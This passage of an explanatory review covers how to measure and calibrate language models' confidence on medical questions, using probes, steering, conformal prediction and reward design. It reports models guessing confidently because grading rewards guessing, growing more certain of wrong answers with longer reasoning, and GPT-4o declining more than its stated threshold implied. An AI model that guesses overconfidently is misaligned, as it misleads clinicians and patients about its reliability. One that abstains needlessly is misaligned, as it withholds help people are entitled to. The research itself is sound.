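Ren and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for incomplete cases. On two sets of consultations, plain stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the best agreement method they list, for both models. With GPT-4.1 on one of these sets, the AUROCs were 0.682 and 0.622. On exam cases the agreement method did better, and the differences were small throughout. The study design may partly explain these results, because each case was revealed bit by bit, which favours any score that rises as the patient says more. An agreement score can't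 rise if the model always answers "flu", from the first message to the last.

When a closed chatbot gives a single answer, its stated confidence is the only estimate available. The studies disagree most about how far to trust this number, but differences in question difficulty explain much of the disagreement. Its usefulness for ranking answers is less settled. On the same 94 ultrasound cases, it worked about as well as sampling 20 answers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was close to worthless for Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone who wants to rely on it therefore has to test it on the model and kind of question they mean to use.

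## Estimating reliability from a model's internal activations

A model that learned only the old citalopram label will answer 60 mg every time, and most of the output-based methods will give that wrong dose a high score. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, computes 4,096 numbers for every token at each of its 32 layers. These numbers might help detect errors that the output-based methods miss.

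A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's internal activations. Outsiders can't use one on closed models such as GPT-5, because companies don't release the activations.

### How to build a probe

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, built probes for four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters:

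1. They took 500 questions from the US medical licensing exam and paired each with its correct answer and with one wrong answer.
2. They put each pair into a prompt asking whether the answer was medically correct, and ran the prompt through a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed.
3. They recorded the activations at the last token, by which point the model had read both the question and the answer.
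4. They fitted a classifier to 400 of the questions, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the labels.
5. They tested it on the other 100. Both versions of a question stayed in the same group, so the probe never saw a test question during training.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

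$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant. For example, with two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.3, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8 and the probe's score is 0.69. The probe is called linear because its score depends on the activations only through a weighted sum. The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest.

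### The argument for probing

Researchers often use probes to argue that a model contains information about its own reliability that it doesn't state. The argument needs four premises:

1. A classifier can predict from the activations how reliable an answer is.
2. The model's output doesn't convey this information.
3. The classifier detects reliability itself, and not some other feature that happens to go with it in the test data, such as wording.
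4. The model uses the information when it decides what to say.

A hospital that only wants to flag unreliable answers does not need the last premise. It could even use a probe that relies on wording, as long as its questions resemble the probe's training data, though such a probe may fail on a new set of questions. If the model's output already conveys the same information, the probe adds nothing.

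### Evidence strength in 22 models

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested an argument of this form using the strength of the evidence behind clinical claims. This differs from a model's own reliability, because the models were reading claims written by other people. The study tested whether the models' activations reflected weak support for a claim even when their output did not.

The study collected 45,134 claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had grades from one of three frameworks, which were converted to high, moderate, low or very low. Two frameworks came from US panels that assess preventive care and community health programmes, and the third ranked clinical trials by their risk of bias. The 22 open models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and included six medical models and four trained to reason. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh fitted a probe to the activations at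 the claim's last token, chose the best layer using one set of claims, and tested the probe at that layer on 3,093 others.

The probes had a median AUROC of 0.718, and each did much better than a probe trained on shuffled grades. When the models were asked to state the grade, their median accuracy was 22.2% without examples and 21.8% with eight examples, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Six models gave no usable grades without examples.

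The probes had a median accuracy of 47.0%. Nearly half of the test claims had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored slightly higher, at 48.5%. Correlation with the true grade is a fairer comparison. Its median was 0.342 for the probes and −0.034 for the grades stated without examples, so the probes' predictions contained some information about the true grade that the stated grades lacked.

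Still, the models had a harder task than the probes. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk of bias ranked within the collection. The probes could learn this scheme from 14,425 graded claims, whereas the models were given at most eight. A doctor would probably also have struggled to grade a finding from a single sentence.

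### What the probes were reading

Tayebi Arasteh then checked whether a claim's wording could explain the result. A classifier that used only counts of words and letter sequences had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe's for any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to these counts didn't improve the AUROC for any model. After the study removed what the counts could predict, the correlation between the probe's score and the true grade fell to 0.114 and wasn't statistically significant in any model.

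The probes had passed an easier test, beating a classifier based on a claim's length, its hedging and the rarity of its words by 0.113. Passing a weak control is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects more than wording. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. The margin is wide, but prompt length is a much weaker control than one based on how often each word appears.

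The evidence-strength probes also transferred poorly. On clinical topics absent from training, the median AUROC was 0.580, with scores ranging from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.0 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores came from topics whose claims shared a single source, which the probe could recognise. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on two grading frameworks and tested them on the third, the AUROC was 0.520, about the same as with shuffled grades. A general representation of evidence strength should have transferred at least partly.

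The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also had the best probe. Larger models usually store more medical knowledge, so this is another sign that the probes were detecting vocabulary.

Evidence strength appeared to be distinct from truth. The collection included 395 medical reversals, once-standard practices that a later trial overturned. The claims for these practices had strong apparent support but were false. In the full collection, the direction for evidence grade predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.842, because grade and truth were strongly associated. In a balanced set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the AUROC fell to 0.504, close to chance. A detector of weak evidence would therefore miss a false claim that is well supported.

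However, the high-grade and low-grade claims in the balanced set came from different sources, so the grade direction may have separated the claims by source rather than by grade. The directions for grade and truth were at right angles, but so are almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Tayebi Arasteh also trained the probes to flag claims with low or very low grades. The median AUROC was 0.692 and the accuracy was 70.6%. Since 73% of the test claims had one of these grades, flagging every claim would have been slightly more accurate, but the scores could still help a reviewer decide which claims to check first. An ordinary text classifier does this about as well and doesn't need access to a model's activations.

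For evidence strength, the first two premises hold, though the comparison with stated grades may not have been entirely fair. The third mostly fails, because the signal is largely in the wording of the claim. The fourth is also unsupported, since adding the grade direction to the activations of six models changed their stated certainty no more than adding a random direction did.

The results for correctness are almost the reverse. Mishra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite their exam questions and answers in the style of a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. When a probe trained on the textbook style was tested on these three styles, its AUROC fell by only about 0.10, so formal exam vocabulary can't explain most of its performance. AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new specialties, but by 0.12 on one set of questions from other exams and 0.21 on MedMCQA. Converting the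 MedMCQA questions to the original format didn't restore performance.

But the probe did no better than P(True), here the probability that the model would answer "Yes" to the same prompt. The output therefore already contained the information about correctness. The probe beat token entropy and agreement between samples by 0.06 to 0.11, though the agreement method used only three extra samples. The probe's raw scores were also badly calibrated.

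### Whether internal confidence affects behaviour

Testing the fourth premise requires an experiment that changes the activations and observes what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) reports such an experiment as part of a four-stage study of when models decline to answer.

In the first stage, models answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, which they recalibrated using other questions, and separately asked the models to state their confidence. In the second stage, they added a fifth option that let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its first-stage confidence predicted which ones it would decline far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence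 of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

The third stage used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

To find the direction *v*, the researchers averaged the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers then added *v*, scaled by α, on 500 other questions, using a positive α to raise confidence and a negative α to lower it. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest negative setting and 7.0% at the strongest positive one. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

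In the last stage, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

The steering result shows that this direction affects behaviour, but it's less clear that the direction represents only confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the direction may partly represent a readiness to answer. They also estimated that 67.1% of steering's effect passed through a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain.

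Even if internal confidence does control behaviour, it can still be wrong. A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in its recalibrated confidence, but it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The recalibrated confidence itself scored 0.62. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model declines because of its confidence, and not because it has privileged access to whether its answer is correct. A model that had firmly learned the 60 mg dose would then be confident internally as well. (The study covers only one-token answers from models that didn't reason first.)

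Detecting a model's errors from its activations does not necessarily make it possible to correct them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied licensing-exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such errors on 1,273 questions, and none improved its accuracy. Steering with a direction shared by all the error types reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, apparently because the direction overlapped with activations the model needed to answer the questions.

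A second probe, which predicted whether an answer was correct, was more useful. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out answers and 0.610 on a separate test set, where it beat five other uncertainty measures that needed only one run. Agreement among ten samples had a higher AUROC, 0.804, so the probe's main advantage was that it needed less computation.

### Where in the network to look

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey with an experiment, compare four places to measure uncertainty. Inside the model, many small components each add an update to a running total called the hidden state, which is what most probes read. The model converts the final hidden state into token probabilities, and the sampled text can then be grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy:

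$$\text{component updates} \rightarrow \text{hidden state} \rightarrow \text{token probabilities} \rightarrow \text{meanings}$$

Each step discards information. For instance, different updates can add up to the same hidden state, and "40 mg" and "forty milligrams" count as the same meaning. An earlier point therefore contains all the information in a later one, but a classifier has to find the relevant part among many more numbers.

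To measure how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They started with the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 sampled answers, then added information from earlier points one step at a time. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three general question sets. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

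| Information given to the classifier | TriviaQA (open-ended) | PopQA (open-ended) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Also component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The gains are small, and were mostly smaller for the other two models. Every row includes the sampled answers, so the table doesn't show how well hidden states would do without them. But the hidden states helped most when the model was confident and wrong, which is where sampling is weakest. Liang and colleagues didn't test this in medicine, but if it holds there, a probe could catch some of the errors that sampling misses because the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times.

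How well a probe estimates reliability depends partly on the labels used to train it. Many of the probes in the survey learn from reference answers, but some learn from another model's judgement or from a score such as semantic entropy. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy avoids repeated sampling, but it also learns to rate a wrong dose as certain if the model gives that dose consistently. To learn that 60 mg is wrong, a probe needs training labels from someone who has checked the current drug label.

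## Why confidence in medical knowledge is hard to calibrate

Confidence scores from a model's text, token probabilities or activations all need to be checked against questions with known answers. In medicine, a single correction won't fix every score, because the error depends on how rare the fact is, how fully the patient describes the problem, how recently the guideline changed and what else is in the model's input. The way developers train and grade models adds to the error.

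### Facts that training text rarely mentions

Models tend to be least accurate on facts that few documents mention. Li and colleagues tested models on 3,000 true-or-false statements, grouped by type of medical concept. The models' accuracy was 95% for proteins and 93% for clinical drugs, but 55% for hormones and 41% for signs and symptoms. Answering "false" to every statement would have scored 75% overall. The difficult categories contained unusual terms, such as swallow syncope (fainting brought on by swallowing), and their terms tended to appear less often in PubMed, a large database of medical papers.

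Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why rare facts produce errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

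Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err<sub>test</sub> is the share of test statements it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible true and false statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

Suppose a fifth of the true statements never appeared in training and follow no pattern. The model classifies them as false, and since true statements make up half the test, it gets 10% of the test wrong. False statements usually far outnumber true ones, and δ is small after the initial training, so at least about 20% of the statements the model generates will be false. A calibrated model has to leave a fifth of its probability for statements it hasn't seen, and it can't distinguish the true ones from the false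 ones.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of the share that never appear, which nobody can count directly. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Medical facts are seldom as arbitrary as birthdays. A model might guess a new antidepressant's side effects from those of similar drugs, though it could hardly guess the 40 mg limit for citalopram that way.

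The medical evidence that rarity harms calibration as well as accuracy is indirect. Li and colleagues plotted calibration for all the statements together and found that the general-purpose models were sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. Of two models with extra medical training, MeLLaMA 13B was close to calibrated above a confidence of 0.5, while Meditron 7B was overconfident between 0.4 and 0.8.

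Li and colleagues also tried retrieval as a remedy. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the true statements from 64% to 99%, but the retriever searched the same collection of facts they had used to write the questions. With retrieved facts, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, labeled nearly every statement true, and its overall accuracy fell from 56% to 34.5%.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who train models to do well on such tests end up encouraging guessing. Kalai and colleagues also argue that adding a few tests for false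 statements won't help much as long as the main tests keep this scoring rule.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

on average, which is above zero only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of four points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

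Results in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) show how much the rule matters. Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical recommendations that had changed, each with "I don't know" as an option. The table shows three OpenAI models' scores per 100 questions under both rules. About 9% of each model's answers were invalid and count as zero.

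| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, four-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 9.3% | 36.7% | 45.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 71.1 | −8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 17.9% | 2.5% | 70.7 | −1.0 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first under the usual rule and last with the penalty. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, moves from last to first because it declined so often. This reversal fits the argument about grading, but it doesn't prove that grading made the newer models guess. Decline rates also varied between closely related models. Google's MedGemma 27B declined 24% of the questions, and a 4-billion-parameter version declined almost none.

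### Training with a calibration reward

Developers can also put the penalty into training. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

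$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is

$$p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The average score is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the chance *p* that the answer is right, and it is then *p*². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1.0 earns only 0.20. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the scoring also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

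Some scoring rules for probabilities, such as the logarithmic score, lack this second property. The logarithmic score adds ln *q* to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn more, because its reward would be 0.

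Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on general-knowledge questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after training with the calibration reward, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the calibration reward.

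That is a large improvement, but an average error of 21 points would still be dangerous for drug doses. The benefit also doesn't always carry over to new subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested a reward based only on the Brier score. On general-knowledge questions like those used in training, it reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.16. On mathematics questions, the ECE barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.33, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to the confidence a model states during its reasoning. None of these three papers trained a model on medical questions.

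Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, set a different main target. They mainly rewarded a model when its stated confidence in each sentence matched how consistently it gave the same information across repeated samples. The model also had to predict how well it had matched them. If 80% of its sentences had a matching confidence and it predicted 50%, the accuracy of its self-assessment was

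$$Z = 1 - (0.5 - 0.8)^2 = 0.91$$

Training multiplied that part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z* for attempts with better-than-average matching, so the most accurate self-assessments had the most influence.

After training on 2,000 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 8B's matching score rose from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Without the self-assessment step, the score was 0.51. GPT-5, which had only special prompting, scored 0.61. The reward also included terms for correctness and ordinary calibration, but its main term can't correct a firmly learned mistake. A model that wrongly answers 60 mg in every sample would match its samples perfectly by stating 100% confidence.

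### Long reasoning and familiar patterns

When a model reasons at length, it builds each step on the text it has already written, so it can write several paragraphs supporting a mistaken assumption it made near the start.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five general sets of questions. The models often stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. The study also varied how much two of the models reasoned. On difficult science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. But on a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and the ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

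They then looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. Additional reasoning made the models more confident in the same wrong answers, with average confidence rising from the lowest to the highest effort level by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

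To improve calibration, Mei and colleagues gave the model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating a confidence. This worked for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made calibration worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a hospital would have to test the method on its own model.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, looked for misplaced certainty in medicine by writing 100 questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient is on blood thinners, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. Five doctors averaged 66%, while the best models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 52% and 48%. On a question about measuring blood pressure, o1 recommended a forehead cuff, which doesn't exist.

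The researchers estimated the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs. Even the best models' answers were consistent far more often than they were correct. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the researchers designed the questions to mislead them, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But newer models can also repeat wrong answers, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the ultrasound cases.

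### Questions that leave out the patient

A model can reproduce a drug's label perfectly and still be overconfident when the right answer depends on patient details that the question leaves out. In the earlier citalopram example, a model that answered 40 mg with a confidence of 0.95 would be right for only 75% of the people who asked.

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu and colleagues measured how well software can detect vague medical questions. They had GPT-4o make medical exam questions vaguer by removing details, using broader words or adding mild contradictions. The usual measures of uncertainty barely distinguished the vague questions from the clear ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.9998 without repeated sampling.

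That near-perfect score may overstate how well the probe detects vagueness. GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions and none of the clear ones, so the probe may partly detect GPT-4o's style, much as the evidence-strength probes detected wording. The probe also can't detect false information about the patient in a clearly worded question.

The proposed remedy is to ask for clarification when the probe's score exceeds 0.5. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the vague licensing-exam questions from 48.6% to 59.4%, and the average gain across four models and three sets of questions was 9.5 percentage points. However, the software simulated the patient's reply by replacing each flagged question with the original clear version. Real patients may not know the missing detail or may misunderstand the request.

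### Guidelines that change after training

Guan and colleagues built their questions by comparing successive versions of guidelines from the same organisation. Each question offered an option from the current guideline, one from an older version, two that matched neither, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation 15.1% of the time and one of the other two wrong options 2.9% of the time. Most of its mistakes were therefore answers that had once been correct, and a model may give such answers consistently and with high confidence.

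Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date the model's training data ends. Lowering the model's confidence only on anything published after that date would therefore not fully solve this. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training text because fewer papers have cited them yet. If so, a model can be as unreliable on a guideline change as on a rare fact for years after the change enters the training data.

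The models were also poor at identifying when a recommendation applied. In another test, the researchers asked them whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 changed its answers at the right point for only 3.6% of the guideline changes, and for 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. A model like this can't reliably lower its confidence in a recommendation to account for its age.

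Retraining is one remedy. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) turned current cancer recommendations that Qwen3 4B rejected into training questions. The most effective format grouped related cases under a shared list of possible answers, so the model had to distinguish between similar recommendations. With this format, accuracy on 1,992 cancer-staging cases rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, close to the 65.1% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. Other formats with the same content reached about 62%.

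Two methods that edit individual facts in a model lowered its score on a broader test of clinical conversations from 0.247 to below 0.10, whereas the best retraining format raised it slightly, to 0.263. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured stated confidence, so it is unclear whether a retrained model expresses less confidence in the recommendations it still gets wrong.

### Confidence that gives way under pressure

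A model can consistently answer questions correctly and still be easy to mislead. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions, none specifically medical, that Qwen3 30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. By the usual measure, its confidence and calibration on these questions were both perfect. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

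Their explanation is that a model may have memorised a fact without learning the facts around it. They therefore also asked about related facts and combined the results into one score:

$$S = f_0 \times (f_1 f_2 \cdots f_m)^{1/m}$$

where $f_0$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the shares for *m* related questions. Suppose a model always gives the correct limit for citalopram, but its shares on four related questions about the drug are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The product of the four is 0.09, its fourth root is 0.55, and so the score is 0.55 even though the main answer never varies.

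In a milder test, with a single misleading input, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 28.8% on facts with low scores and by 17.6% on those with high scores. The score thus identifies fragile facts to some extent, but computing it requires knowing the correct answers, so it can be used to audit a model but not to rate a new answer.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer with and without surrounding text. On 100 newly taught facts, its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But a model trained this way on an outdated dose could keep giving that dose even when shown the drug label that corrects it.

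### Temperature scaling

Retraining a model is expensive and impossible for outsiders if the model is closed. Temperature scaling is a cheaper correction that leaves the weights alone. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each option *k*. Temperature scaling divides these scores by a number *T*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The procedure has four steps:

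1. Collect calibration questions with known answers and record the model's raw scores.
2. Try different values of *T* and compute the probability each one gives to the correct answers.
3. Keep the value that gives the highest total log-probability.
4. Use that *T* on every new question.

A *T* above 1 lowers confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it. Suppose the raw scores for citalopram are 4 for 60 mg, 1 for 40 mg and 0 for 20 mg. With *T* = 1, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With *T* = 2, they are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, and the model still chooses 60 mg, which is the wrong dose.

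You can apply the same idea to a stated confidence by raising its odds to the power 1/*T*. For example, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which *T* = 2 reduces to 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75.

GPT-5.6-terra was so overconfident on the painkiller questions that it would need a *T* of around 10, which would turn a stated 0.9 into 0.55 and a stated 0.8 into 0.53. This rescaling would correct its average confidence but would not make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

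### Conformal prediction

The version of conformal prediction described earlier chose its sets of answers by the share of samples that gave each option, but option probabilities work as well. Suppose a clinic wants its sets to contain the correct answer at least 80% of the time and has nine calibration questions:

1. For each calibration question, subtract the probability of the correct option from 1. A large result means that the model gave the correct answer little probability.
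2. Sort the nine results. Say they are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the number of questions plus one by the target, and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth result, 0.60.
4. For a new question, include every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

If the model gives 40 mg a probability of 0.48, 60 mg 0.43 and 20 mg 0.09, the set is {40 mg, 60 mg}, so a pharmacist knows which two doses to check. If one option has a probability of 0.93, the set contains only that option. If the three probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the set is empty, and the clinic should pass the question to a person.

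The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten results are ranked. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine. The sets reach the target even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, though they may then be large.

The 80% is an average over questions. If the model gives 60 mg a probability of 0.97, the set is {60 mg}, which is wrong but looks as certain as any other set with one option. Such errors are part of the 20% that the clinic agreed to accept.

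### When the calibration questions differ from the patients

Both methods assume that the calibration questions resemble the ones the model will be asked in use. A temperature fitted to easy exam questions will be too low for difficult clinical cases, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies if new questions come from a different source.

Calibration can deteriorate sharply on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.07 on questions like those in training and 0.24 on other sets. For Qwen2.5 7B, Liu and colleagues' probe for vague questions had an ECE of 0.05 on licensing-exam questions and 0.25 on an unseen set. Its AUROC remained at 0.999, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the change.

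The answers to calibration questions also go out of date. Huang and colleagues tested their retrained model on lung-cancer questions with a largely outdated answer key, and its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct under the current guideline. If a clinic calibrated its software with such a key, the software would assign too little confidence to current answers and too much to outdated ones.

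A model's confidence can match its accuracy overall but not within each specialty. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 on all of 1,000 calibration questions. It correctly answers 85% of the 800 questions from common specialties and 45% of the 200 from a rare one. Its overall accuracy is 77%, so a single correction fitted to all the questions lowers every 0.9 to 0.77, and the expected calibration error (ECE) becomes zero. The confidence is now 8 points too low in the common specialties and 32 points too high in the rare one.

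Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Prediction sets that contain the correct answer 85% of the time in the common specialties and 60% in the rare one would still meet the 80% target overall. Boie and colleagues found large enough differences between specialties to make this a practical concern.

Calibrating each specialty separately is the natural solution, but it needs far more checked answers. With 50 questions and an accuracy of 45%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Conformal prediction with a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration questions per specialty. With fewer, the rule in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the prediction set has to include every option. Combining similar specialties gives steadier estimates but hides the differences between them.

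### Choosing when to abstain

An abstention threshold is the confidence below which a system declines to answer or passes the question to a person. It should depend on the cost of each kind of outcome. If a wrong answer costs *C* and asking a pharmacist costs *R*, answering is cheaper on average when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *R*, that is, when

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as a call to the pharmacist, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. For a question about when to take a vitamin, where a mistake is perhaps twice as bad as the call, 50% would be enough. A single threshold for all medical questions will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

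This calculation treats confidence as a probability, so it fails if the confidence is miscalibrated. Correcting GPT-5.6-terra's confidence on the painkiller questions would stop wrong doses from passing as 95% certain, but every answer would then have a confidence near 0.55, so all the questions would go to the pharmacist.

A clinic can choose a confidence threshold based on how often the model's answers were correct, rather than take its confidence scores at face value. The clinic sorts its calibration answers by confidence and finds the lowest threshold above which enough of them were correct. It should then check that threshold on new questions, because the threshold that looks best on one set does so partly by luck. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in 20 accepted answers is wrong, the clinic would need 59 accepted answers in a row without an error, and another 59 for each specialty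 it wanted to check separately.

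## How a belief and a piece of evidence should be combined

A clinic with calibrated confidence scores knows how often the model's stored answers are right, but it still needs a rule for cases where a retrieved page gives a different dose from the model's. Bayes' rule can be used here, and it needs three numbers: the model's confidence, the probability that the page would give its dose if that dose were correct, and the probability that the page would give that dose if it were wrong.

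### Bayes' rule with two doses

Suppose a model gives 60 mg, the old maximum for citalopram, a probability of 0.8 and gives 40 mg the remaining 0.2. The software then fetches a page that states 40 mg. If *e* stands for the page's statement, Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(40 \mid e)}{P(60 \mid e)} = \frac{P(40)}{P(60)} \times \frac{P(e \mid 40)}{P(e \mid 60)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the page's statement is if 40 mg is correct than if 60 mg is.

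If pages of this kind are right 95% of the time, whichever dose is true, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the odds of 40 mg rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 19 = 4.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so 40 mg now has a probability of 4.75/5.75 = 0.83, and the system should switch to it. If such pages are right only 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2.33, the odds are 0.58 and the probability is 0.37, so the system should keep 60 mg but lower its confidence from 0.8 to 0.63.

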